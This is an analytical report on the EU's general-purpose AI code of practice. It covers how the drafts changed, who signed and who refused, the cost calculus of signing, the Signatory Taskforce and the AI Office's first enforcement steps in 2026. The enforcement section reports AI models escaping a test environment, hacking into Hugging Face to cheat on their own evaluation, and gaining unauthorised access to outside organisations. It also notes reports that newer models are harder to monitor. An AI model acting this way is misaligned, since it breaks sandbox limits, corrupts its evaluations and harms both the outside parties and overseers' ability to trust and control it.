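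This result fits the campaigners' explanation better. Someone at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had resisted external evaluation, "but it is nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The companies gained more where they reportedly fought harder. Still, this compares only two clauses, and the account of how hard they fought comes from an anonymous source outside the companies. The chairs may also have removed the dataset check because it had become so weak by March that it was hardly worth keeping.

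The providers' explanation better fits the change to the publication requirement. The Act gives little support for requiring publication, and the chairs began to relax the requirement in December 2024, about seven weeks before Meta and Google publicly criticised the code. A company could have privately threatened to refuse before then, but the chairs openly recorded the providers' argument, which was good enough to explain the change without a threat.

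The chairs noted broad agreement that incident reporting was important, so companies may hardly have objected to the stricter rules on it. If so, the stricter deadlines are weak evidence against the campaigners' claim that companies had great influence, because they show little about what happened when companies did object. For the same reason, counting the clauses that became stricter and those that became weaker would be a poor test of that influence.

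Google's complaint about being outnumbered also explains little about how the disputed clauses changed. Those clauses did not move steadily away from the developers' positions, as they should have if the chairs had followed the majority of participants. The complaint may be accurate about the large meetings, but the developers had other ways to make their case.

The chairs' explanation is the hardest to test because it overlaps with the campaigners'. Both groups accept that the chairs changed the text after hearing from providers, but they disagree about whether the chairs did so because the providers were right or because the providers could refuse to sign. Settling this would require knowing how the chairs would have treated the same comments from companies that had to join. The chairs' notes are useful evidence of their reasoning, but people can usually give a respectable reason for a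 concession they made under pressure.

### What the dates and the wording can show

Written comments on the second draft closed on 15 January 2025, the provider workshops were planned for the following week, and the public threats came in early February. The third draft followed in March, so its timing does not show which of these influenced it. The chairs had also warned in December that they might not have reviewed the passages they had left unchanged, which means a clause that changed in March may have been awaiting review since the first draft.

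Between March and July the chairs had even more to consider at once, including written comments from every group, the American government's letter, the complaints from members of parliament, and perhaps the private meetings that Nemitz and Oueslati describe. In the second and third drafts, they had attached notes on their changes to each part of the safety section, but Samwald and colleagues' final chapter has no such notes.

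Individual phrases can also mislead readers about whether the code became weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory sees a broad pattern between the second and third drafts in which firm duties became "best efforts" and "reasonable efforts". But the second draft already asked only for "reasonable and proportionate efforts" in checking datasets, and the important change was that companies had much less to check. The campaigners also write that a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a promise of reasonable efforts. But the third draft kept the ban, except for open-source models, and added a separate promise to reduce the risk of infringing output. The chairs also changed "commit to" in the safety measures to "shall" in the third draft and "will" in the final text, which on its own made the code neither stricter nor weaker.

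The campaigners' explanation does not fully account for Meta's decision in July to reject the final text. Unlike the toughest firm in Manzini and Mariotti's model, Meta evidently did not get everything it wanted. The chairs may have aimed the concessions at companies that might still sign, such as Google, or they may not have been trading concessions for signatures at all.

The minutes of the provider workshops, the dated comments from each company and the version that some companies reportedly saw before publication would help decide between these possibilities. If that version still contained the check on datasets, someone removed the check after the companies had read it. If the check was already gone, private access to that version cannot have caused its removal, although earlier lobbying might have.

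## Signing, partial signing and refusal, from July 2025

The code the chairs finished in July 2025 was milder on several points than the draft Google and Meta had criticized in February. Google signed it and Meta refused. Each company had the same duties under the AI Act whether or not it signed, so each was choosing how to prove compliance and, to some extent, how closely the AI Office would check it.

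### The first 26 signatories

The European Commission set no deadline, but it asked companies that already had general-purpose models on the market to sign before 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties began to apply. On 1 August it announced that 26 companies had signed the whole code, as Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Aleph Alpha from Germany and Cohere from Canada. Many of the others were little known, such as Accexible, Lawise and Open Hippo.

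The large developers signed with different degrees of enthusiasm. Anthropic said the code advanced "transparency, safety and accountability", but added that Europe would benefit only if it implemented the rules thoughtfully. OpenAI also promised to sign, while Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would say only that his company was likely to. A week before the deadline, Google and Amazon still declined to comment, according to Kroet and Hess, in *Meta won't sign EU's AI Code, but who will?*

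Two days before the list came out, Google announced that it would sign. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the final version came "closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals", but that the Act and the code could still slow the development and use of AI in Europe. His comment fits the campaigners' view that concessions won Google's signature. It would also fit if Google had always meant to sign and wanted to keep up the pressure for looser rules.

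Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) concluded that many companies had complained about the code but preferred signing to risking non-compliance or harm to their reputations. That may be right, but signing in August 2025 committed a company to very little at first, because the Commission could not fine any provider for another year and a signatory could withdraw at any time. The signatures therefore show that companies found the code tolerable, but are weak evidence of how much they would change to comply with it.

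The total of 26 is also a poor measure of how many developers of the most capable models accepted the safety commitments. Providers without such models may sign the Safety and Security chapter too, and the Commission expects those that do to name the models they will apply it to. Companies that only plan to provide a general-purpose model can also sign the code. The Commission's list does not separate these groups or show which small firms signed the optional chapter.

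The membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, offers a rough substitute. Five of its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the whole code, and Meta did not sign. With xAI included, six of these seven American developers accepted the safety chapter. Losing one of them would matter more for systemic risk than losing a dozen firms that have no model that poses such risk.

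### Meta turns down every chapter

Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the code, before the Commission and the member states had finished assessing it. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also endorsed the complaints of European companies, whose chief executives had asked earlier that month for a two-year pause in applying the rules. He thought the code would hold back developers of advanced models and European businesses that wanted to build on them.

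Kaplan's complaint about scope has some merit, because the code contains details that the Act does not, such as the use of outside evaluators. But it does not explain why Meta rejected all three chapters. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers told they can opt out* that the Commission had confirmed, the day before Meta's announcement, that companies could choose among them. Meta could have signed only the Transparency chapter, which mostly covers information that the Act already requires.

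Meta may have found something unacceptable in each chapter. Unlike the signatories of the disinformation code, it could not opt out of individual measures, so one unacceptable measure was enough reason to reject a whole chapter. It may also have wanted to make a political point, which a partial signature would have made less clear. The American government sided with Meta and, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

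Meta belongs to the EU codes on hate speech and disinformation. In 2026 the European Commission also named it among the signatories of a code on labelling AI-generated content, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed too. So Meta's objection is to the general-purpose AI code, or to what signing it would have meant in the summer of 2025, rather than to EU codes in general.

### xAI and the Chinese developers

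xAI is the only company that the Commission lists as a partial signatory. It accepted the chapter with the heaviest duties for a developer of advanced models and turned down the two that apply to every provider. One of these was the Copyright chapter, over which industry had fought hardest during the drafting. For an authority that worries mainly about severe accidents, xAI's partial signature is worth more than a full signature from a firm whose models carry no systemic risk.

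None of the large Chinese developers signed. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual study of how much developers disclose, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed, nor had any other company in their sample from outside Europe and the United States. The sample had only three such companies, and Cohere, which is Canadian, declined to take part in the study. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's reasons for not signing are unclear.

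Some companies may have declined to sign because they release their model weights. Of the five companies in the index that did not sign, four had published the weights of their leading model: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. Among the eight full or partial signatories, only IBM had done so. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from some of the documentation, so these providers have less to gain from an easier way to prove compliance. Companies that release weights may also find the safety commitments harder to keep, because a developer cannot withdraw a model or add safeguards to every copy once other people have downloaded it.

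This pattern is based on 13 companies, and IBM signed even though it publishes model weights. But if the pattern holds more widely, the code is weakest where developers have the least control over a model after its release.

### Eight names disappear

The Commission updates its list of signatories without publishing a history of the changes. Copies from different dates show several.

| List | Full signatories | Changes since the previous list |
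|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 | |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA joined; "re-inventa" replaced "Re-AuditIA" |
| August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta joined; eight names disappeared |
| September 2026 | 21 | None |

xAI appears separately on all four lists. In February 2026 the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories, which matches the April total once xAI is included, so Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA had probably joined by then.

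The names that disappeared between April and August 2026 were Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. The European Commission gives no reason on its page. The companies may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have removed firms that did not provide a general-purpose model and had no plans to. Some may have closed or changed their names, as Re-AuditIA apparently had.

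It seems more likely that the list was tidied before enforcement began than that eight firms each chose to leave, although no public evidence settles the matter. A firm without a general-purpose model had no fine to fear under these rules, and a firm with one would have faced more questions outside the code. The timing could still suggest a retreat, because the Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August, and platforms had dropped many of their disinformation commitments shortly before auditors were due to check them.

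The number of full signatories fell by a quarter, after first rising slightly, but every large developer on the first list was still there in September 2026. The total alone is a misleading measure of participation, because coverage of the most capable models hardly changed.

### What a signature changes

The Commission promised to judge signatories by the code. It warned non-signatories to expect a gap analysis and more requests for information and access, because it would know less about how they comply. These requests could cover a model's entire lifecycle, including every modification.

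The European Commission also promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith during the first year, and said it would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Commission had no power to fine anyone during that year, so the promise protects signatories mainly if the Commission later examines what companies did between August 2025 and August 2026.

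Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to the European Commission. A company with only older models could therefore wait to see how the AI Office treated the signatories before deciding whether to sign. But developers of advanced models release new ones often, and the Act applied to those immediately.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents even though both had signed the whole code.

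Companies that don't sign the code may still have to meet its standards. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is his reading of the requests.

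Gry Hasselbalch, a scholar of AI ethics, went further and told Kroet and Hess that signing was "just a formality", since companies such as Meta would have to read and follow the code anyway to understand the Act. That is too strong, because a company that hasn't signed can still argue that a different or cheaper measure is adequate, while a signatory has promised to use the one in the code.

### When staying out saves money

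Google's safety tests do nothing to discharge Meta's duties, so the AI code doesn't allow the free riding in economists' basic model, where a few firms meet the whole industry's target and the others pay nothing. The code also stays in place if one company leaves, so no signatory has to stay in merely to keep a harsher law away from everyone. The law already applies, and each company can compare its own costs inside and outside the code.

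Let *C* be the cost of carrying out the code's measures and *O* the cost of the measures that the company would choose for itself. Outside the code, the company also faces an extra cost *E* for proving compliance and answering requests, an extra expected cost *F* from fines, and a cost *R* to its reputation. It saves by staying out only if

*C* − *O* > *E* + *F* + *R*.

| Term | What is known | What is unknown |
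|---|---|---|
| *C*, the code's measures | The text of the commitments | What they cost each company beyond its existing practice |
| *O*, the company's own measures | They must be "adequate" under the Act | How much less than the code the AI Office would accept |
| *E*, proof and requests | The Commission expects an explanation from outsiders and may ask them for more information and access | How many extra requests it will make and how much work they will take |
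| *F*, fines | The maximum fine, and the rule that the Commission must take commitments under the code into account | How far staying out changes the chance of a fine or its size |
| *R*, reputation | Refusal draws criticism in Europe | How much customers care, and what a company gains elsewhere by refusing |

Suppose the code's measures would cost a company 10 million euros a year, while its own measures would cost 7 million. If not signing adds 2 million in paperwork and requests, the company saves 1 million a year by staying out, before counting fines and damage to its reputation. If its maximum fine is 3 billion euros, an extra 1-in-3,000 chance of that fine each year would cost it 1 million on average and cancel the saving. The break-even chance would be higher if the Commission usually imposes less than the maximum. Even so, for a very large company, a small increase in the risk of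 a fine can outweigh what it saves on compliance.

A small company faces a maximum fine of 15 million euros, so the same additional chance of a fine would have an expected cost of only 5,000 euros. Paperwork probably matters more to such a company, because it has few lawyers to write a gap analysis and a ready-made form can save it much of that work. This may help explain why so many small firms signed.

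Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which would make both *E* and *F* positive, but the sign of *F* is less certain. As with the disinformation code, breaches of specific promises are easier to prove than breaches of a law's general wording, so the AI Office may need more time and evidence against a company that has not signed. Refusing to sign could therefore bring a company more scrutiny but less risk of losing a case.

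A company that wanted the American government's goodwill in the summer of 2025 might have improved its reputation there by refusing, which would make *R* negative. The balance also differs between developers, because a company with little revenue or property in the EU has less business there to lose and may worry less about a fine that the Commission would struggle to collect.

Companies that did not sign can still free ride to a limited extent, by copying the methods signatories work out and by benefiting if the signatories' care makes the public trust AI models more. But they have no seat on the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the code consistently. If the taskforce settles what counts as good practice, a company that refused to sign may later have to meet a standard its competitors helped to set.

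A company can make the same comparison for each chapter separately. xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter makes sense if it expected that chapter's commitments to be less of a burden than the extra proof and scrutiny it would face without signing, and expected the reverse for the other two chapters. The companies' figures are private, so outsiders can work out when refusing makes sense but not whether Meta or xAI calculated correctly.

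### Signatories and the Transparency Index

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index offers the most direct comparison of signatories and non-signatories so far. Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclosed about topics such as their training data, computing power, risks and usage policies. The eight signatories, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average than the five non-signatories.

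| Choice on the code | Scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all of it | IBM 95, Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18 | 49.4 |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI 14 | 14 |
| Did not sign | AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Midjourney 14 | 33.8 |

Some of these scores follow from the averages and differences that Wan and colleagues report. Their text also gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one place, but only the higher figures are consistent with the overall averages.

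Wan and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the code, and the timing supports this. They assessed the models that companies regarded as their best in May 2025 and collected most of the information in May and June, before the code was final. Companies could still correct or add to their entries in August and September, and these changes raised the average score by almost 10 points. Companies that had just signed might have disclosed a little more at that stage, but most of the gap must predate the signatures.

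They did find one sign that the code had affected what a company disclosed. Google added harmful manipulation, one of the code's four mandatory risks, to its safety framework. A count of indicators would barely reflect this change in the subject of a disclosure.

The average also depends heavily on a few companies. Without IBM, the signatories' lead shrinks from 11 points to 4, and without IBM and Writer, they fall about 2 points behind. Removing only the signatories' best performers would be unfair, though, and if AI21 Labs, a high-scoring non-signatory, is also removed, the signatories lead by 6. xAI refused the Transparency chapter, so a study of transparency could reasonably count it as a non-signatory, which would increase the original 11-point lead to 19.

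Selection is the more serious problem, since companies that already disclosed a lot had less to change by signing. The index contains a hint of this. Seven of the 13 companies wrote a report on their own practices for Wan and colleagues, who had to search for public information about the other six. The companies that wrote reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Five of the eight signatories had written a report, compared with two of the five non-signatories.

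The signatories' lead shrinks when companies that wrote their own reports are separated from those that did not. Signatories scored about 8 points higher than non-signatories in the first group, but only 2 points higher in the second. Companies willing to fill in a researcher's questionnaire may also be more willing to sign a voluntary code, since both choices could reflect the same general attitude to disclosure. The groups are far too small to measure this properly.

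Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, and three of those four had signed. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know more about a model because they take on some of its risks when they build it into their products. Such customers could give a developer a reason both to disclose more and to sign the code, even if the code had no effect on disclosure.

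xAI does not fit the idea that only careful companies sign. It earned no points for disclosing its models' risks or how it reduced them, yet the safety chapter is the one it accepted. It may have had good safety practices that it kept private, or it may have had a great deal to change. If it had a lot to change and keeps its commitments, its signature could do more than that of a company such as Anthropic, which already disclosed much of this information.

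Rishi Bommasani, one of the study's leaders, also helped write the code, as the study discloses. He may have had an interest in making the code look effective, but the study's interpretation makes it look less effective.

Later editions could provide a better test by comparing how much each company's score changes after August 2025. They would need to keep the same indicators, but only nine of the 100 carried over unchanged from 2024 to 2025. The indicators would also have to cover the code's commitments. Signatories send most of their documentation to the AI Office or to companies that build on their models, so a firm could keep every commitment without gaining a point for public disclosure. If scores on training data rise among signatories and non-signatories alike, the cause is more likely to be the Act's requirement to publish a summary of that data than the code.

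## Updating, monitoring and enforcing the EU code in 2026

The companies that signed the AI code in 2025 accepted many terms that no regulator had yet applied. Signatories of the safety chapter, for example, promised to promote a "healthy risk culture". On 30 January 2026 the AI Office set up the Signatory Taskforce, where it and the signatories discuss how to carry out such commitments.

### Inside the Taskforce

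The AI Office chairs the Taskforce and convenes its meetings. Only signatories may join, and they are free to decline. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that most signatories had joined by early February. The Taskforce must meet at least once a year and had held its fourth meeting by 17 July.

The Taskforce's influence is informal. Members exchange views on how to apply the commitments, comment on guidance, and hear what the AI Office expects of companies. Companies outside the group can still respond to the AI Office's public consultations, which the Taskforce does not replace. They can also read summaries of the Taskforce's meetings, but these are general and leave out commercial secrets.

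Non-signatories therefore lose early information and a chance to argue their case in meetings. For example, if members ask whether a simpler way of documenting a model would satisfy the Transparency chapter, and the AI Office agrees that it would, they can adopt it at once. Meta, which has to explain how its own measures compare with the code's, might keep producing more elaborate documentation because it doesn't know that the simpler version is enough.

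CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at the July meeting, the AI Office explained how companies could study how a model is used after release to find risks that earlier tests had missed. The AI Office also went through a copyright measure requiring signatories to let rights holders find out about the software that collects training data, including whether it obeys robots.txt.

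For a code that some developers have not signed, the most important subject was "marginal-risk" clauses. These clauses, such as the one OpenAI added to its framework in April 2025, let a developer go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe one, even if that competitor never signed the code. The AI Office told members to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. That limits the damage a careless outsider can do, but a lot depends on what counts as exceptional when several companies release new models every few months.

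### Updates need new signatures

The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, so the first review should come by the summer of 2027. The office may propose changes in response to developments in the technology, the risks or its experience with the Act. But it cannot simply amend the text that companies have signed. According to the European Commission, it will send signatories any new version "for their consideration" and invite them to sign it. Signatories may also withdraw at any time, whereas companies leaving the EU's product-design agreements are expected to give a month's notice.

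These rules let a company resist a stricter update. Suppose the code's measures cost a company 10 million euros a year. Staying out would cost it 11 million, with 7 million for its own measures and 4 million in paperwork, expected fines and lost reputation. The company signs because that costs less. If an update raises the cost of the code to 12 million, the company does better to refuse.

The result changes if the AI Office also starts to expect more from companies outside the code. If the company then had to spend another 1.5 million on its own measures, the difference would fall to 3.5 million and signing would again be cheaper. Companies can therefore resist an update more easily if the AI Office keeps accepting the old level of precaution from non-signatories.

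A large developer might only need to threaten during the drafting that it would not sign, as Meta and Google hinted in February 2025. The threat might carry more weight in 2027, because the Commission would risk losing a signature it already had rather than failing to win a new one. The Commission also gave up some leverage in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus removed its power to make a code generally valid across the EU. It could still find the existing code inadequate and write common rules, but that would mean abandoning the text that most leading developers follow.

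The Commission's published answers about signing leave unclear what happens to a signatory that declines an update. If the company may keep relying on the 2025 version, it loses very little by refusing, and the stricter text binds only the companies that accept it. If the old version lapses, the company becomes a non-signatory and has to prove compliance another way. The AI Office would have much more leverage in the second case, so it has good reason to decide the matter before proposing changes.

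Platforms cut their commitments by almost a third when the EU's disinformation code took on a new legal role in 2025. To cut theirs, AI companies would have to give up a whole chapter of the general-purpose AI code rather than single measures, which would be more noticeable, and they would lose more by doing it.

The AI Office can also clarify the code without changing it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which requires a company to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk internally: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets these terms from their wording, context and purpose, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist.

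Such a checklist could make a vague promise easier to verify, and companies don't have to sign anything new. But an interpretation is limited by the code's text. For instance, it could not restore the check on other parties' datasets, because the chairs removed that commitment before anyone signed. A company that finds an interpretation too strict can still withdraw, and Taskforce members can comment on guidance before it becomes final.

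### The first requests for information

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can require documents and information under Article 91 of the Act, evaluate a model and demand access to it under Article 92, and order corrective measures under Article 93, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, also lists the power to fine. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents in public, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

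Enforcement for models that were on the market before August 2025 starts only in August 2027. The delay matters most for models with public weights, which businesses can keep running for years. The Estonian company Floxy, for example, switched to DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek first released in December 2024.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitored the way models were used after release.

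The Commission did not name the recipients of its information requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and more than 30 companies about copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives a similar total but does not separate the two subjects. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

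A request for information comes before any formal investigation, and receiving one does not mean a company is under suspicion. If the company fails to reply, the Commission can issue a further request and then impose a fine. All enforcement steps publicly known by early December were such requests.

Some of these questions followed serious accidents. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

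In November the Commission asked the companies more questions. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

The AI Office has sources of information beyond what companies tell it. In August it opened a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. These could matter most for commitments that leave no public trace, such as limits on staff access to model weights. Employees can see whether such limits exist even when researchers can't tell from the company's website.

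### A small office and a slow start

In July, Stan counted 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models. The New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 people in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). With replies due from more than 30 companies, the unit has little more than one person per company to handle the replies and evaluate models, although other staff may handle the copyright questions.

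This shortage affects participation in two ways. The Commission has warned non-signatories to expect more questions, but staff have to write those questions and read the replies. Companies have less reason to sign if they doubt that the AI Office can follow up. A small office also has more to lose if signatories leave, because it saves a lot of work when companies report against a common text.

The AI Office is also working out how to test models. In November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* sought experts for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of another workshop, on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. The definition of a qualified evaluator will directly affect signatories, because the code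 lets them use their own tests if they search properly and find no one who qualifies. A demanding definition would make each evaluation more trustworthy, but it could make the exemption easier to use because fewer evaluators would meet it.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. Another member, Brando Benifei, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. Euractiv had reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act, so Benifei's complaint may be about the timing of that notice. In an open letter, three non-profit groups called on EU leaders to check companies' claims, such as those about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what the companies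 themselves declare.

The complaints about speed are only partly fair. The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after gaining its powers. By comparison, the Commission took two years to fine X after opening proceedings under the Digital Services Act. But a developer can release several generations of a model in two years, so a pace that is normal for regulating platforms could leave the AI Office investigating models that nobody uses any more.

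The law itself causes another difficulty, which a larger staff would not solve. The New York Times found that it was unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face hack, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Many of the code's safety commitments apply before release, so the Commission may lack the power to enforce some of them.

### Whether refusing has led to harsher treatment

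There is no public evidence that the Commission has treated non-signatories differently in practice. It has not published who received its requests, how many recipients had or had not signed the code, or any decision that mentions a company's signing status.

The code had 22 full and partial signatories in August 2026. If more than 30 companies received requests, at least nine of them had not signed, even if every signatory received one. This does not show that non-signatories were more likely to receive a request, because many other non-signatories may also provide general-purpose models.

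Virkkunen said the Commission sent copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Neither reason depends on whether a company signed the code. Non-signatories could still be overrepresented in that group, since companies that disclose little may also be reluctant to sign. They would then have received the questions because their summaries were missing, and a signatory without a summary would have received them too.

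Virkkunen said the Commission had left some providers out of its safety questions because it had already been in close dialogue with them for months. Signatories have more opportunities for such dialogue, partly through the Taskforce, so they may have avoided some formal requests. But Virkkunen did not name the companies, and a non-signatory could also have been talking to the Commission.

The best-known case shows that signing the code does not protect a company from questioning. The Commission publicly confirmed that it had put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories. Borak also mentions Meta among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents, but reports of the November questions name only OpenAI and Anthropic. This does not show that the Commission was harder on signatories, because their incidents may have been more serious and it may have questioned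 Meta in private.

The AI Office could settle the question by publishing how many requests it sent to each group and on what grounds. A fair comparison would also need to account for how many advanced models each company offers and whether it had a recent accident.

### How much of the frontier the code covers

A signature applies to a provider, so the table lists leading developers with their main model or family of models. Their signatory status comes from the European Commission's September 2026 list. The Commission declined in September to say which model versions were available in the EU, so the last column shows only whether people or businesses there can use a developer's models, which may not include the newest version.

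| Developer | Main model or family | Choice on the code | Availability in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Signed all of it | Businesses use it; newest version not confirmed |
| OpenAI | GPT | Signed all of it | Yes, through ChatGPT; newest version not confirmed |
| Google | Gemini | Signed all of it | Yes; newest version not confirmed |
| xAI | Grok | Signed the safety chapter only | Yes, through X; newest version not confirmed |
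| Meta | Muse Wonder | Did not sign | Muse agent available since December 2026; model behind it not confirmed |
| Alibaba | Qwen (open weights for many versions) | Did not sign | Siemens builds it into its software |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek (open weights) | Did not sign | Businesses run it |
| Moonshot | Kimi (open weights) | Did not sign | Businesses reported to use it |
| Zhipu | GLM (open weights) | Did not sign | Businesses reported to use it |

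Four of the nine developers accepted the safety chapter, including the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, the products Meta compared its own model with. The code therefore covers much of the frontier, but none of the leading Chinese developers that release model weights for anyone to download.

Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October, and its chief AI officer said it matched ChatGPT and Claude in coding and in financial and legal work. Meta offered the model to developers and planned to use it in the paid version of its Muse agent (Constantin, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, 2026). The agent became available in the EU on 7 December (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026). If the paid version there also uses Muse Wonder, a company that rejected the whole code supplies one of the strongest models available to European consumers.

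Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the Act's exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, it very probably carries systemic risk in the Act's sense, so publishing its weights would hardly reduce Meta's duties. A month later, however, Constantin writes that those duties depend on whether Meta publishes the weights.

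The same reasoning applies to the Chinese models, although their size alone does not determine their status. The Act's presumption depends on training computation, whereas Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) puts the line at 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a 70-billion-parameter model would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations only after training on about 24 trillion tokens.

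The code can also cover a smaller share of AI use without any company leaving it, if customers switch from signatories' models to those of non-signatories. In June 2026, American export controls briefly took one of Anthropic's leading models offline worldwide, which made European businesses worry about relying on American suppliers. Huxiu describes a growing number of companies moving work to Chinese models, whose developers have not signed the code, partly because of this worry and partly to save money. Floxy reportedly cut its costs by about 92% when it switched to DeepSeek.

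### A code that nearly 200 organisations signed

The EU has a second AI code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. It accompanies Article 50 of the Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Huxiu reported about 190 signatories the next day, and 高 reported more than 180 ten days later. Meta signed it, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

The totals are not comparable with the 22 signatories of the general-purpose code, because Article 50 applies to far more organisations. Developers must make sure that chatbots tell people they are talking to an AI, and that AI-made text, images, audio and video carry a mark that software can detect. Organisations that only use AI have duties too, such as labelling deepfakes. A shop whose cameras read customers' emotions to choose advertisements must put up a notice.

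These duties are also less demanding for a developer of advanced models. A company can mark images without letting outsiders test a model before release, explaining the model's risks to the AI Office, or withholding the model if those risks are too high. Many companies already had the necessary tools. OpenAI, for example, was using Content Credentials, which attach information about a file's origin, and SynthID, a hidden watermark. Some signatories may have had little to change, like printer manufacturers that were already designing for ENERGY STAR.

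Developers also got extra time, until 2 December, to add machine-readable marks to systems that were on the market before 2 August. Newer systems had to comply at once, and organisations that use AI got no extra time for their labels and notices.

Meta's choices are the most useful comparison, because it refused the code for general-purpose models but signed the one for Article 50. The maximum fine is the same under both sets of rules, and signing either code makes it easier to show compliance. The Article 50 code's lighter burden is a good explanation for the difference, but timing may also have mattered, because Meta made the second decision about a year after the first, when the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers.

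The main Chinese model developers are also missing from this code, and Lenovo is the only Chinese signatory that Huxiu names. The article suggests that signing to gain access to the European market might lead China to restrict exports of the developers' most advanced model weights, while staying out means higher compliance costs and no say in how the rules develop.

That explanation comes from a commentator, and it fits the general-purpose code better than this one, because committing to mark images does not require sending model weights abroad. The technical work is also unlikely to be the obstacle, because China has required labels on AI-generated content domestically since September 2025.
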